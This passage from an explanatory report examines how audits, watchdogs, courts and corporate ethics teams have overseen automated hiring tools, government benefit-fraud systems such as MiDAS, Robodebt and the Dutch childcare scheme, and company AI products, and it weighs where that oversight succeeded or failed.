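Pymetrics and HireVue invited outsiders to audit their hiring software, and critics objected mainly to the terms of the audits. HireVue controlled the scope and publicity of its audit, and Raji and colleagues describe the public accounts of it as conflicted.

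This objection can apply even if the auditors did everything right. Suppose they correctly find that one assessment gives men and women similar scores. HireVue's customers may conclude that its products are fair and accurate, although the audit covered only one kind of fairness in one product. The auditors can't easily correct that impression if HireVue controls the publicity.

Pymetrics' audit was more open in one respect, because it appeared as an academic conference paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, whose methods other researchers can examine. But *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists Pymetrics co-founder Frida Polli among the audit paper's authors. An auditee that helps write the report can correct factual errors, but it can also soften the conclusions. Financial auditors let managers comment on a draft without making them co-authors, and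 the same arrangement would have worked here.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

The audit must report an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women's impact ratio is their rate of 0.4 divided by the men's rate of 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

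In the law's first months, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. The law covers an employer only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can buy the same program but weight its score differently, and only one will need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the result, in which nobody can class a missing audit as lawful or unlawful.

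Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for one violation. A published audit with a low ratio could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs far more, so saying nothing is often the better financial choice.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. But applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

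New York State's Comptroller, an elected official much like the state auditor in the invented city, then audited the department. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the audit report, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

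Employers might have been able to justify some of these potential violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. Enforcers most need to find employers that do not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, but a statement from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble in those cases.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These steps required an auditor with a legal right to examine the enforcer, since the employers' audits had not led to any of them.

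### What the New York audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit conducted under the law that they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, published in 44 reports. Some of the researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the analysis.

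In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, but that is a share of the 386 individual ratios in 13 reports, not a share of audits. The 15 or so low ratios could have been spread across all 13 reports, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Galdón-Clavell mistakenly cites the 96 percent as the share of audits that passed.

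The ratios were often unreliable anyway, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 white applicants pass a screening program, as do 45 of 100 black applicants. The impact ratio for black applicants is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. Now suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their race:

| If all 50 were black and | Black applicants who passed | Impact ratio |
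|---|---|---|
| none of them passed | 45 of 150 (30%) | 0.60 |
| all of them passed | 95 of 150 (63%) | 1.27 |

A ratio of 0.9 could therefore be consistent with anything from severe disadvantage to a clear advantage. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were distributed like the known applicants, the share would be 28 percent.

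An audit published by one employer could also be based largely on applicants to other companies. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even though one may reject everyone below a score of 80 and another everyone below 50. Gerchick and colleagues found that different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue tools with identical results.

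When there isn't enough real data, the law allows audits to use test data. About one in six reports used it, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will be about equal across groups, whatever the actual tool does.

Some of these faults come from poor auditing and others from limited access. Employers usually rent the software, so neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or the program's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access and what evidence to collect. If a careful auditor asks for much more than the minimum, an employer who wants a cheap audit can hire someone else.

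Stronger access rights might not have been enough, since the Digital Services Act auditors Zornetta studied had such rights and still struggled. But platforms must respond to their auditors' recommendations, whereas a New York employer doesn't have to respond to a low impact ratio.

### Why some audits lead to repairs

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because the companies responded, so it's a poor guide to what the average audit achieves. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 341 audits. Galdón-Clavell, who describes the survey, names scope, organisational context and access as recurring limitations of these audits.

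Several features of *Gender Shades* probably helped. It compared competing companies on the same test, so a customer could see that Microsoft did better than IBM. It reduced the problem to a number that fits in a headline. The companies could also improve that number fairly cheaply without abandoning the product. IBM and Microsoft cited better training data when they explained their updates.

New York's audits have almost none of these features. Employers post them on their own websites in different formats, and the city keeps no central collection. Some employers post each new audit at the same web address, replacing the previous one. An applicant would have to search for hours to find out whether one employer's tool is fairer than another's, and might still need a job from the employer with the less fair tool.

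The law led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the rules, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. It isn't clear whether this helped applicants. The people who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires employers to audit them.

### False approval or a first step

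Critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none, because it makes a product seem safer than anyone has shown it to be. There is good evidence for this from New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even where the race or sex of most applicants was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed anyone. News outlets wrongly told readers that the law made companies prove their software wasn't sexist or racist.

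Defenders reply that nobody starts with good standards, and that a city has to require some audits before it can learn which ones are useless. Wright and colleagues describe the New York law as creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with methods. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the law the most developed audit mandate, but notes that what it means to "audit" an AI system often remains vague.

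The reply is convincing only when the weak audits are public. The law makes employers report how many applicants they left out, so Gerchick and colleagues could show that the missing data might change the results. They used what they learned to propose better rules, such as a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format and a ban on overwriting old audits. If employers had published only the word "passed", outsiders would have had nothing to correct. HireVue's non-disclosure agreement made this kind of criticism much harder.

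Neither side has shown what happens to applicants. The critics would be right if employers used a flattering audit to keep a biased tool they would otherwise have dropped, and the defenders if impact ratios improved as employers and auditors gained experience. Researchers would need to follow the same tools for several years to test this, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

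## Government failures: who noticed and who could stop them

Governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands each wrongly demanded money from many thousands of people on benefits. All three had appeal procedures and outside watchdogs, and in each case somebody noticed the problem long before the government fixed it.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that could decide by itself that someone had obtained benefits by fraud. The program followed fixed rules. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it treated an unreturned questionnaire or certain multiple-choice answers as fraud. The agency then demanded the money back, plus penalties of up to four times the original amount.

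The state had designed the program to run without human intervention. The program decided most fraud cases alone and referred some to an investigator. Claimants could appeal to an administrative law judge. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings, and that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. Deb Fragel, an advocate who went to these hearings with claimants, said she had been telling the agency all along that its fraud findings had no merit.

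The agency therefore had good evidence from the cases it lost, but a judge's decision to cancel one penalty doesn't stop the program. Also, only about one case in 14 got a hearing. The agency later counted 4,955 fraud cases from this period that were appealed and 62,784 that were not.

In August 2015, after 22 months, the agency stopped letting the computer issue fraud findings. By then it faced the backlog and months of critical reports on local television, and the public record doesn't show which of these mattered most. It also withdrew 8,500 cases from the judges so its own staff could review them first.

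The state's Auditor General published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016, half a year after the shutdown. A second report in April criticised how the agency told people what they were accused of. The auditor had not stopped the system, but the audits gave other people evidence they could use. Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress, cited the number of fraud cases in a state audit when he asked the governor to have every case reviewed.

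The governor's office replied that state law didn't allow it to reopen cases more than a year old. Levin said the US Department of Labor disagreed, because the state hadn't followed federal rules when it first handled the cases (Michigan Public, 2016). The federal government could also withhold $100 million from the state, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016). Few of the overseers described so far have had similar leverage.

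### What the 93 percent figure means

The most quoted fact about MiDAS is that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. The figure comes from a review that covered 22,427 cases and ended in late 2016, and accounts differ on who carried it out. FOX 17 (2016) attributes the review to the unemployment agency. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) adds that the agency worked with the US Department of Labor, and gives the number of cases that were not fraud as 20,965. WDET reported in May 2016 that the Auditor General had found almost all of the accused innocent, but that was seven months before the review's results came out, and the auditor's February report had counted the outcomes of appeals.

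So insiders produced the most damaging number in the whole affair, although they did so under heavy outside pressure. The agency's own final account, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers every fraud finding that nobody had appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Reversed cases (approximate) |
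|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency reversed almost half of the cases in the second row even though investigators had looked at them, which suggests that adding a person isn't enough. The 41-point difference between the rows doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the program may have sent them a different kind of case.

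A reversed fraud finding also didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency says that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat, though it had an interest in describing its mistakes this way. The distinction still matters because fraud requires intent, and a program that treats an unreturned questionnaire as fraud has no evidence of intent.

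The state had a financial reason not to look too closely. Penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature, which is supposed to oversee the agency, had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

### Nine years to a settlement

Courts acted slowly. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped the state from collecting on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed each one (Associated Press, 2017). In a separate class action for damages, begun in 2015, the parties spent three and a half years litigating whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that they had missed a six-month deadline (Gorchow, 2019, *Those Wronged By Unemployment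 System Get Their Chance*).

The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the shutdown. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, so the average payment would be at most about $6,700. The agency was separately refunding more than $20.8 million after its own reviews. In the federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2023 for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

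Michigan's auditor had a legal right to examine the agency, but Escher, Banovic and Green (2026) found that the agency's reliance on a software vendor had left the auditor without usable data. In response to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed an ageing system and dependence on the vendor for its difficulty in making necessary changes. A state can avoid some of these problems by requiring data exports and auditor access in the purchase contract, which is much easier before it signs than afterwards.

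### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on an arithmetic mistake that lawyers had spotted before the scheme began. It divided the tax office's yearly total of a welfare recipient's income by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks.

Suppose someone is out of work for the first half of the year, correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights, and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The computer averages the yearly total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and flags that amount as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Anyone who disagreed had to prove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) notes that some people never received the letters, some of which went to the wrong address, and that officials then assumed the debt was real. It counts 470,000 debts worth more than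 A$1 billion.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reconstructed the history in its 2023 report. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, which required using the income a person actually earned each fortnight. An early briefing to the minister said the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet said it would not. The scheme started as a pilot in 2015 and grew quickly in 2016.

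Frontline staff also noticed that the debts were wrong. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, to explain why. The scheme continued for more than two years after that.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017, after a wave of complaints. Its April report criticised the letters, the website and the burden on claimants, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and didn't challenge the scheme's legality. Ministers and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal history and withheld relevant documents. It also criticised the office for accepting too readily what the departments told it. Even an ombudsman whose selection and funding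 are fully independent of an agency may depend on that agency for the facts.

The tribunals came closer to stopping the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It could have gone to a higher division of the tribunal, which published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound the department in other cases. Decisions at Carney's level were not published, so other people with the same kind of debt could not find out about the ruling. The government didn't renew Carney's appointment when it ended later that year.

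In 2018 the Department of Social Services asked a private law firm for advice, and the firm's draft also concluded that averaging was unlawful. The department left it as a draft. As the client, it could decide whether the opinion would ever count, which is the basic weakness of relying on hired consultants for oversight.

The scheme ended in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, when the government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from a legal aid organisation. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The government repaid the money plus A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

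### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands the software was a smaller part of the problem, though *Can AI be Auditable?* holds the childcare benefits algorithm responsible for false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The tax administration's risk model picked applications for closer checks, and until 2018 it counted a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families came under suspicion instead because investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childminding agency. The rule that ruined people required parents who couldn't account for a small part of their costs to repay the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

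An independent auditor who had tested only the model would therefore have found the discrimination and missed the rule.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax administration, wrote that it had acted improperly towards the parents at one childminding agency and should compensate them. Managers didn't follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who had investigated the same case, also recommended compensation. The tax administration didn't act on that recommendation either, and neither Palmen nor the Ombudsman could force it to.

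The courts should have been able to stop these failures, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Judges are about as independent as an overseer can be, yet for years their independence didn't help the parents, because the court read the law the same way the tax administration did.

Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL made the affair a national story from 2018, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. When some parents asked for their own files, the tax administration sent pages that were almost entirely blacked out. In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled that the tax administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the administration €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented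 Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government had promised every wronged family at least €30,000, or €600 million for 20,000 families, and the final bill is running to several times that.

### Who noticed and who had power

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Claimants' advocates, appeal judges | Department lawyers, then frontline staff | Parents and their lawyers, a legal adviser inside the tax administration |
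| Outsiders who looked but couldn't stop it | Auditor General, who reported after the shutdown | Ombudsman, tribunal members | National Ombudsman |
| What brought change | Appeals backlog and publicity, then federal pressure and lawsuits | A Federal Court case | Journalists and parliament, then a change in the court's position |
| How long the practice lasted | 22 months | More than four years | Until 2018 for the nationality factor and 2019 for full repayment |
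| Known cost | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | A$751 million repaid, plus A$587 million in compensation | At least €30,000 for each family |

In Australia and the Netherlands, insiders knew the most about the problems and knew early. Their employers could ignore them because the warnings stayed internal. If Australian law had required the department to publish its legal advice or give it to the Ombudsman, the 2014 warning might have ended the scheme before most of the debts existed. It's hard to be sure, because ministers wanted the savings and could have asked parliament to change the law, though they would have had to do so publicly.

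Outsiders in all three countries mostly worked from individual complaints, which made it hard to discover a fault that affected everyone. The agency could also contain such a fault by conceding the few cases that people fought.

### A system that a city stopped in time

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that a government can stop a faulty program before it does much harm. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* with Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, describes the project.

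The developers left nationality, gender and age out of the model but still tested it for bias. It wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so they adjusted the weight of cases in the training data until the gap largely disappeared. The city also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the project and presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group that represents people on benefits. The council opposed the plan, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

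In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, and now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the project, which had cost roughly half a million euros.

A measurement on live cases and a politician willing to accept the result were enough to stop Smart Check. No outside body with legal powers had to step in. The advisers who objected earlier had been right to worry, although they could not have predicted this particular failure. Amsterdam's officials also had the recent Dutch childcare affair in mind and knew the consequences they might face if they ignored a bad result. A pilot is also easier to abandon than a system like MiDAS, which had already cost tens of millions of dollars and was bringing in penalties when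 its faults became obvious.

### Getting hold of the evidence

Many people who challenge an algorithm in court never see how it worked. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, benefits and criminal justice. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got at least partial access to the evidence, and in one of the 11 where they got none.

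The study's method accounts for some of the gap between 93 percent and 9 percent. Stewart searched legal databases, which gave about 800 initial results, and added cases from regulators, academic surveys, journalists and campaign groups. The cases taken from regulators were consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, all of which count as successes under the study's definition. One person coded every case and recoded 50 of them two weeks later, with 94 percent agreement on access. That shows consistency, though a second coder might have read the cases differently.

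The coding of borderline cases is a bigger problem. Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a program penalised applicants over 50, and as having no access if they could only say that it was biased. Challengers with a strong case would tend to be counted as having partial access for that reason alone. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains part of the association, and does not argue that giving everyone access would raise their chances to 93 percent.

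Court rulings on TrueAllele, commercial software that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample, give firmer evidence that access can be hard to get. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to the program's source code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one refusal, the court relied on published validation studies. A New Jersey court later pointed out that the program's developer had written six of seven such studies.

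The same New Jersey court had reason to worry about hidden code. In an earlier case, a judge ordered the release of a similar program's code, and reviewers found that the program, FST, left out certain weakly informative data. The published method didn't mention this omission, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Cen and colleagues write that challengers must show why they need the code, but often can't do so without seeing it.

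Agencies can also argue against disclosure by pointing to the human overseer. In a Canadian immigration case, the government described its software as only a way to display an applicant's information to the officer who decides. Cen and colleagues reply that the display can include a risk score and lets officers pick from ready-made reasons for refusal. Green's second objection applies here in court, because the officer's discretion protects the software from examination.

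### How officials and companies resist

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of whoever built, used or governed an AI system. They gathered candidate cases from the AI Incident Database, two earlier academic collections and the press, and had 87 after removing duplicates. They screened these and stopped adding cases to the study when further ones showed nothing new. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and settled these by discussion.

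They sort the responses into six strategies: deny responsibility, deny or play down the harm, restrict people's ability to challenge, justify the algorithm, avoid scrutiny, and delay or make limited concessions. The benefit scandals contain clear examples of three. Michigan tried to restrict challenges with its one-year limit on reviews and six-month limit on lawsuits. The Dutch tax administration avoided scrutiny by blacking out files. Australia conceded Carney's rulings one by one but kept sending out debt notices.

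Pi and colleagues sometimes class regulators among the challengers, because regulators can also reach the limits of their power. Clearview AI has not paid its European data protection fines, and it has no offices or assets in the EU that an authority could seize.

The list is useful to anyone planning a challenge, who can expect to meet several of these strategies in turn. It can't show how common the strategies are, because a collection of disputes leaves out agencies that fixed the fault after the first complaint.

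### The cases nobody hears about

The same gap affects every lesson from MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch affair. Suppose 100 agencies each plan a faulty fraud-detection program. Internal reviewers quietly stop 70 of them, the other 30 go into use, and journalists expose five. Anyone who studies only those five will find that internal review failed every time, although it stopped 70 of the 100 programs. If the reviewers had stopped none and journalists had still exposed five, the five scandals would look the same.

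Researchers also choose cases for what they can observe in them. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) included MiDAS among its six cases because it was the only one in which the full cost of reversing a system was observable. That is a sensible way to study reversals, but it doesn't show how often agencies get into such trouble.

The Robodebt case alone proves that a government can run an unlawful scheme for years after its own lawyers have warned against it. To learn how often internal review succeeds, however, researchers would have to start from a list of planned systems, such as the proposals that Canadian departments put through impact assessments, and follow all of them, including those that never launched. Even Amsterdam's success is public in such detail only because the city let reporters examine the model and its test results.

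## Company ethics teams and review boards

Technology companies also have people who try to stop harmful products before launch, and their successes are as hard to count as those of a government's internal reviewers. Some are employees on an ethics or "responsible AI" team, while others sit on committees of executives or boards of outsiders. Few laws require any of these bodies, so a company that creates one can usually ignore or abolish it.

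Most research on company ethics teams and review boards relies on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who try to make companies' AI fair, safe, private or explainable. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. This research therefore shows much more about what the work is like than about whether it makes products safer.

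### Responsibility without authority

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at large companies with offices in California. It calls them "ethics owners", after the corporate habit of saying that someone "owns" a project. Nearly all of them said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Their companies often hadn't settled where the job belonged, or whether an ethics owner should report to a technology executive or to someone like the chief lawyer.

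By 2023 some companies required an ethics review before release, much like a security review. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in 2023, and found that product managers still made the final decision. One scientist, whose company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, said that before a major launch their team was told it had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

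Ethics staff had more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One team got a fairness measure into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product, but couldn't make the engineers act on it. Another team found even measurement difficult because it had no access to a version of the product that matched what customers used. It had to write programs to collect the data, much as an outsider would.

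Some of the staff didn't want more authority. They saw their job as informing product managers, who also have to consider cost and usefulness. This division of labour is sensible when managers take the information seriously, but when they don't, the ethics team lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

Legal arguments were the most effective. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who says regulation requires a change can override any number of unhappy executives. But relying on them also narrowed the work. Some teams shifted their focus away from explaining AI decisions to users and towards legal compliance, and a product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk.

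### Deadlines and metrics

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues report on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff. They found that launch dates, performance metrics and constant reorganisation all hindered ethics work. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model, when the only choices left were a quick patch or a missed deadline. Several interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, which is consistent with the argument for internal audits.

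Metrics are a problem because companies reward employees for numbers such as revenue and monthly users, which don't count the harms that employees prevent. One intern's team had to prove that a platform would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down, but the intern never saw evidence that strong. The intern also had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried.

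Four of the interviewees worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. One, a director, had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Better forms and checklists may not help if employees are reluctant to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve one organisation's templates and audit procedures, but found that this reluctance was the more pressing problem. Some ethics staff get around it by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. That works when fixing the harm also improves the product, as with a chatbot that insults its users, but not when a profitable feature harms people who never use it.

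### Who carries the risk

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations. Of these people, 11 did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. In several cases the employer created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. Some volunteers then had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews.

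The jobs have since become more formal. Deng and colleagues find more dedicated roles and more routine fairness testing in studies from 2023 onwards. However, more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed mention that companies often give the work low priority. These studies are not fully independent, because the field is small enough that some people have probably taken part in several. Researchers have also mostly asked ethics staff about their obstacles, not the managers who overruled them.

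Several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and online safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). Bove (2023) reported on two of these companies in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, so its cut did not end internal oversight there.

Internal oversight is better protected for health software in England. *Building and Governing AI Systems* describes standards that require both the manufacturer and the organisation using the software to name a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration. An employer can replace the officer but can't leave the post empty to save money.

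Employees who object to a launch may also put their careers at risk. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started a company's AI ethics work, then left for fear of having to become a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees mentioned what had happened to Timnit Gebru at Google. Many of the people they contacted declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the study may have missed the worst experiences.

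### The disputes at Google

Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Both also co-wrote the 2020 framework for internal audits. Late that year, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or to remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google refused the conditions and ended her employment in December.

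Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on reducing models' bias and energy use. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers in much less than two weeks.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching company messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google also announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures.

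Raji and colleagues treat the episode as a conflict of interest, because language models later became central to Google's products. The conflict would exist even if Google's account were entirely accurate, because the same employer judged whether the research was sound, decided whether it could be published and controlled the researchers' jobs. If Google had let an outside scientist settle disputes over papers, it would have been easier to tell a fair criticism of the paper from an attempt to suppress it.

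### Products that reviewers stopped

Internal review has also led companies to turn down business. In September 2020 Google's cloud division considered using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, but refused after weeks of internal discussion, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The reviewers feared the system would perpetuate biases such as those around race and gender. Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), another version of the same Reuters investigation, adds that Google blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft restricted software that mimics voices, and IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced face recognition system.

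Fortune (2022) reports that Google's cloud division also turned down a customer that wanted to use breathing and tone of voice to measure how stressed callers to its support centres were. Google thought the technology was too dangerous.

Panels of executives or other leaders made the decisions that Reuters described. Microsoft set up its ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018, Claims Journal reports. An executive on such a panel can refuse a sale, which most interviewed ethics staff couldn't do. Participants at a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues wanted companies to give veto power to employees at several levels.

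Review can also change a product without stopping it. At one company, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a new generative AI product. The product team kept the feature it most wanted to sell but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that a review committee at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

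The companies' own ethics chiefs told Reuters about the vetoes, so these examples can't show how often internal review succeeds. Refusing one customer's unusual request is also probably easier than delaying a product on which the whole company depends. Two of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that staff already knew about some of the generative AI faults that made headlines after launch.

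Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the auditee did not carry out. This is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so it would include an auditor who had nineteen of twenty recommendations carried out.

### Advisers from outside

Google announced an external council in March 2019 to advise it on AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether outside advice works, but it shows how easily a company can close a body that exists only as long as the company wants it to.

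In 2019 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell it. The advice was public, so Axon would have had to reject it publicly. Axon may also have wanted to avoid selling a product that didn't yet work well, which would have made the advice easy to accept. About six years later, in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon cameras.

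The board had less success with drones. In 2022 a majority of its members advised Axon not to run even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board on this much broader plan. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

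Resigning was the last way members of Axon's board could influence the company, and they could do it only once. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon's next body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, gives feedback on a limited number of products. After losing a critical board, Axon could still decide what the new council would review.

### Meta's Oversight Board

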